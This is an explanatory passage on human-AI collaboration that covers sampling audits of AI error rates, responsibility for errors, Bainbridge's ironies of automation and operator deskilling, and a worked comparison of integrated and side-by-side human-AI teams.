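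When people check a sample of an AI's finished work, how many cases they should recheck depends on the margin by which the AI's error rate falls below the accepted limit. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows that the number of expert checks is inversely proportional to the square of this margin. If a hospital accepts 5% errors, certifying an AI that makes 4% takes about four times as many checks as certifying one that makes 3%. Letting the AI release more answers can shrink the margin if the additional answers are less accurate.

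Checking a sample of an AI's work can be a slow way to detect a decline in its accuracy. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans a week and a radiologist rechecks one in twenty. If the AI's error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the hospital would need to recheck about 260 scans, which would take about five weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Rechecking more scans after an update or a change of scanner would shorten the delay when it matters most.

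*Responsibility for errors.* Silicon Continent points out that when an AI drafts a document and a person signs it, banks, regulators and clients still need someone to blame, and no one can sue or fire the AI. The signature means little if the signer saw only the last page of a long block of AI work. When cases are routed to either an AI or a radiologist, it would be unfair to blame the radiologist for a scan they never saw. The person who approved the routing threshold is a better choice, if they can also change it and have the sampling results to judge it by.

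### The ironies of automation

Thresholds and boundaries depend on the person still being able to do their share. Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" explain why the person may lose that ability. They come from industrial plants where a control system ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong.

Expert operators who only watch the controls for a long time may lose their skill. Instead of changing a process with a few smooth adjustments, they may overshoot and have to correct themselves, as inexperienced operators do. Yet operators usually take over because something unusual has happened, when they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned by running plants manually, an advantage the next generation wouldn't have.

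Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over immediately lacks that awareness and must decide with very little information.

Asking operators to watch more closely is not a solution, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the employer installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may also be unable to judge whether those decisions are right.

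Bainbridge's remedies include a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of hiding a growing fault. The most reliable systems may need the largest training budget, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies this reasoning to language models. Autopilots reduce pilots' workload mostly when it is already low, and an aid that helped air traffic controllers detect conflicts did not lighten demanding routine work such as handing over aircraft. Programmers have likewise been most confident in using AI for short, repetitive code. If the AI takes the easy work, the person spends the day on hard cases and also has to check the AI's work.

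Some recent evidence of weaker skills comes from a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin, described in *Augment Engineering*. Developers who handed over their coding tasks entirely became somewhat more productive but understood the code less well and were worse at debugging. Poor understanding of the code is close to Bainbridge's loss of awareness, and poor debugging matters most when the AI fails. But if the developers chose how much to hand over, the weaker ones may have handed over more. Both this experiment and the chess-club trial, in which students with unlimited AI help learned less, are also better evidence of a failure to learn than of the loss of an old skill.

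Bainbridge noted that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves, so both kinds of team should occasionally test people without the AI.

### How the two designs compare

| | Integrated team | Side-by-side team |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The person spends time on every decision | The person does only their share, plus handovers |
| Main costs | Human attention, and practice with the AI | Setting boundaries, briefing and sampling |
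| Typical error | The person accepts a wrong answer or overrides a right one | Nobody sees the AI's confident mistake, or it passes into the next step |
| What fails when the AI improves | Overrides spoil more right answers than they fix, and users' sense of its errors goes out of date | Old thresholds send the person cases the AI now does better, and the person gets less practice |

Suppose an AI improves until it is right on 98% of all cases. A side-by-side team that still sends 20 cases in 100 to a person who is 80% accurate will get 94.4 right, 3.6 fewer than the AI alone. An integrated team whose human member corrects 20% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers will get 96.4 right. The side-by-side team loses more here, but its manager can fix the problem by changing the threshold for sending cases to the person, while the integrated team has to change a person's habits.

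Better design can delay the point at which an integrated team does worse than its AI would alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that when people double-count evidence, an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with them. Training people or giving them a clearer display can raise the level of AI skill at which this happens. But if the person and the AI rely on largely the same information, it happens as soon as the AI becomes better than the person.

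When a human and an AI divide a task by steps, an improvement in the AI can suddenly make the old division wrong. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, one step is easy for the AI and the other is hard. As the AI's success rate on the easy step rises from 90% to 92%, the best arrangement stays the same and saves only about six more seconds of human time. Between 92% and 95%, the AI also becomes good enough at the hard step to do both steps as one block, and the saving is almost three minutes. A firm that kept the old division would miss nearly all of that saving.
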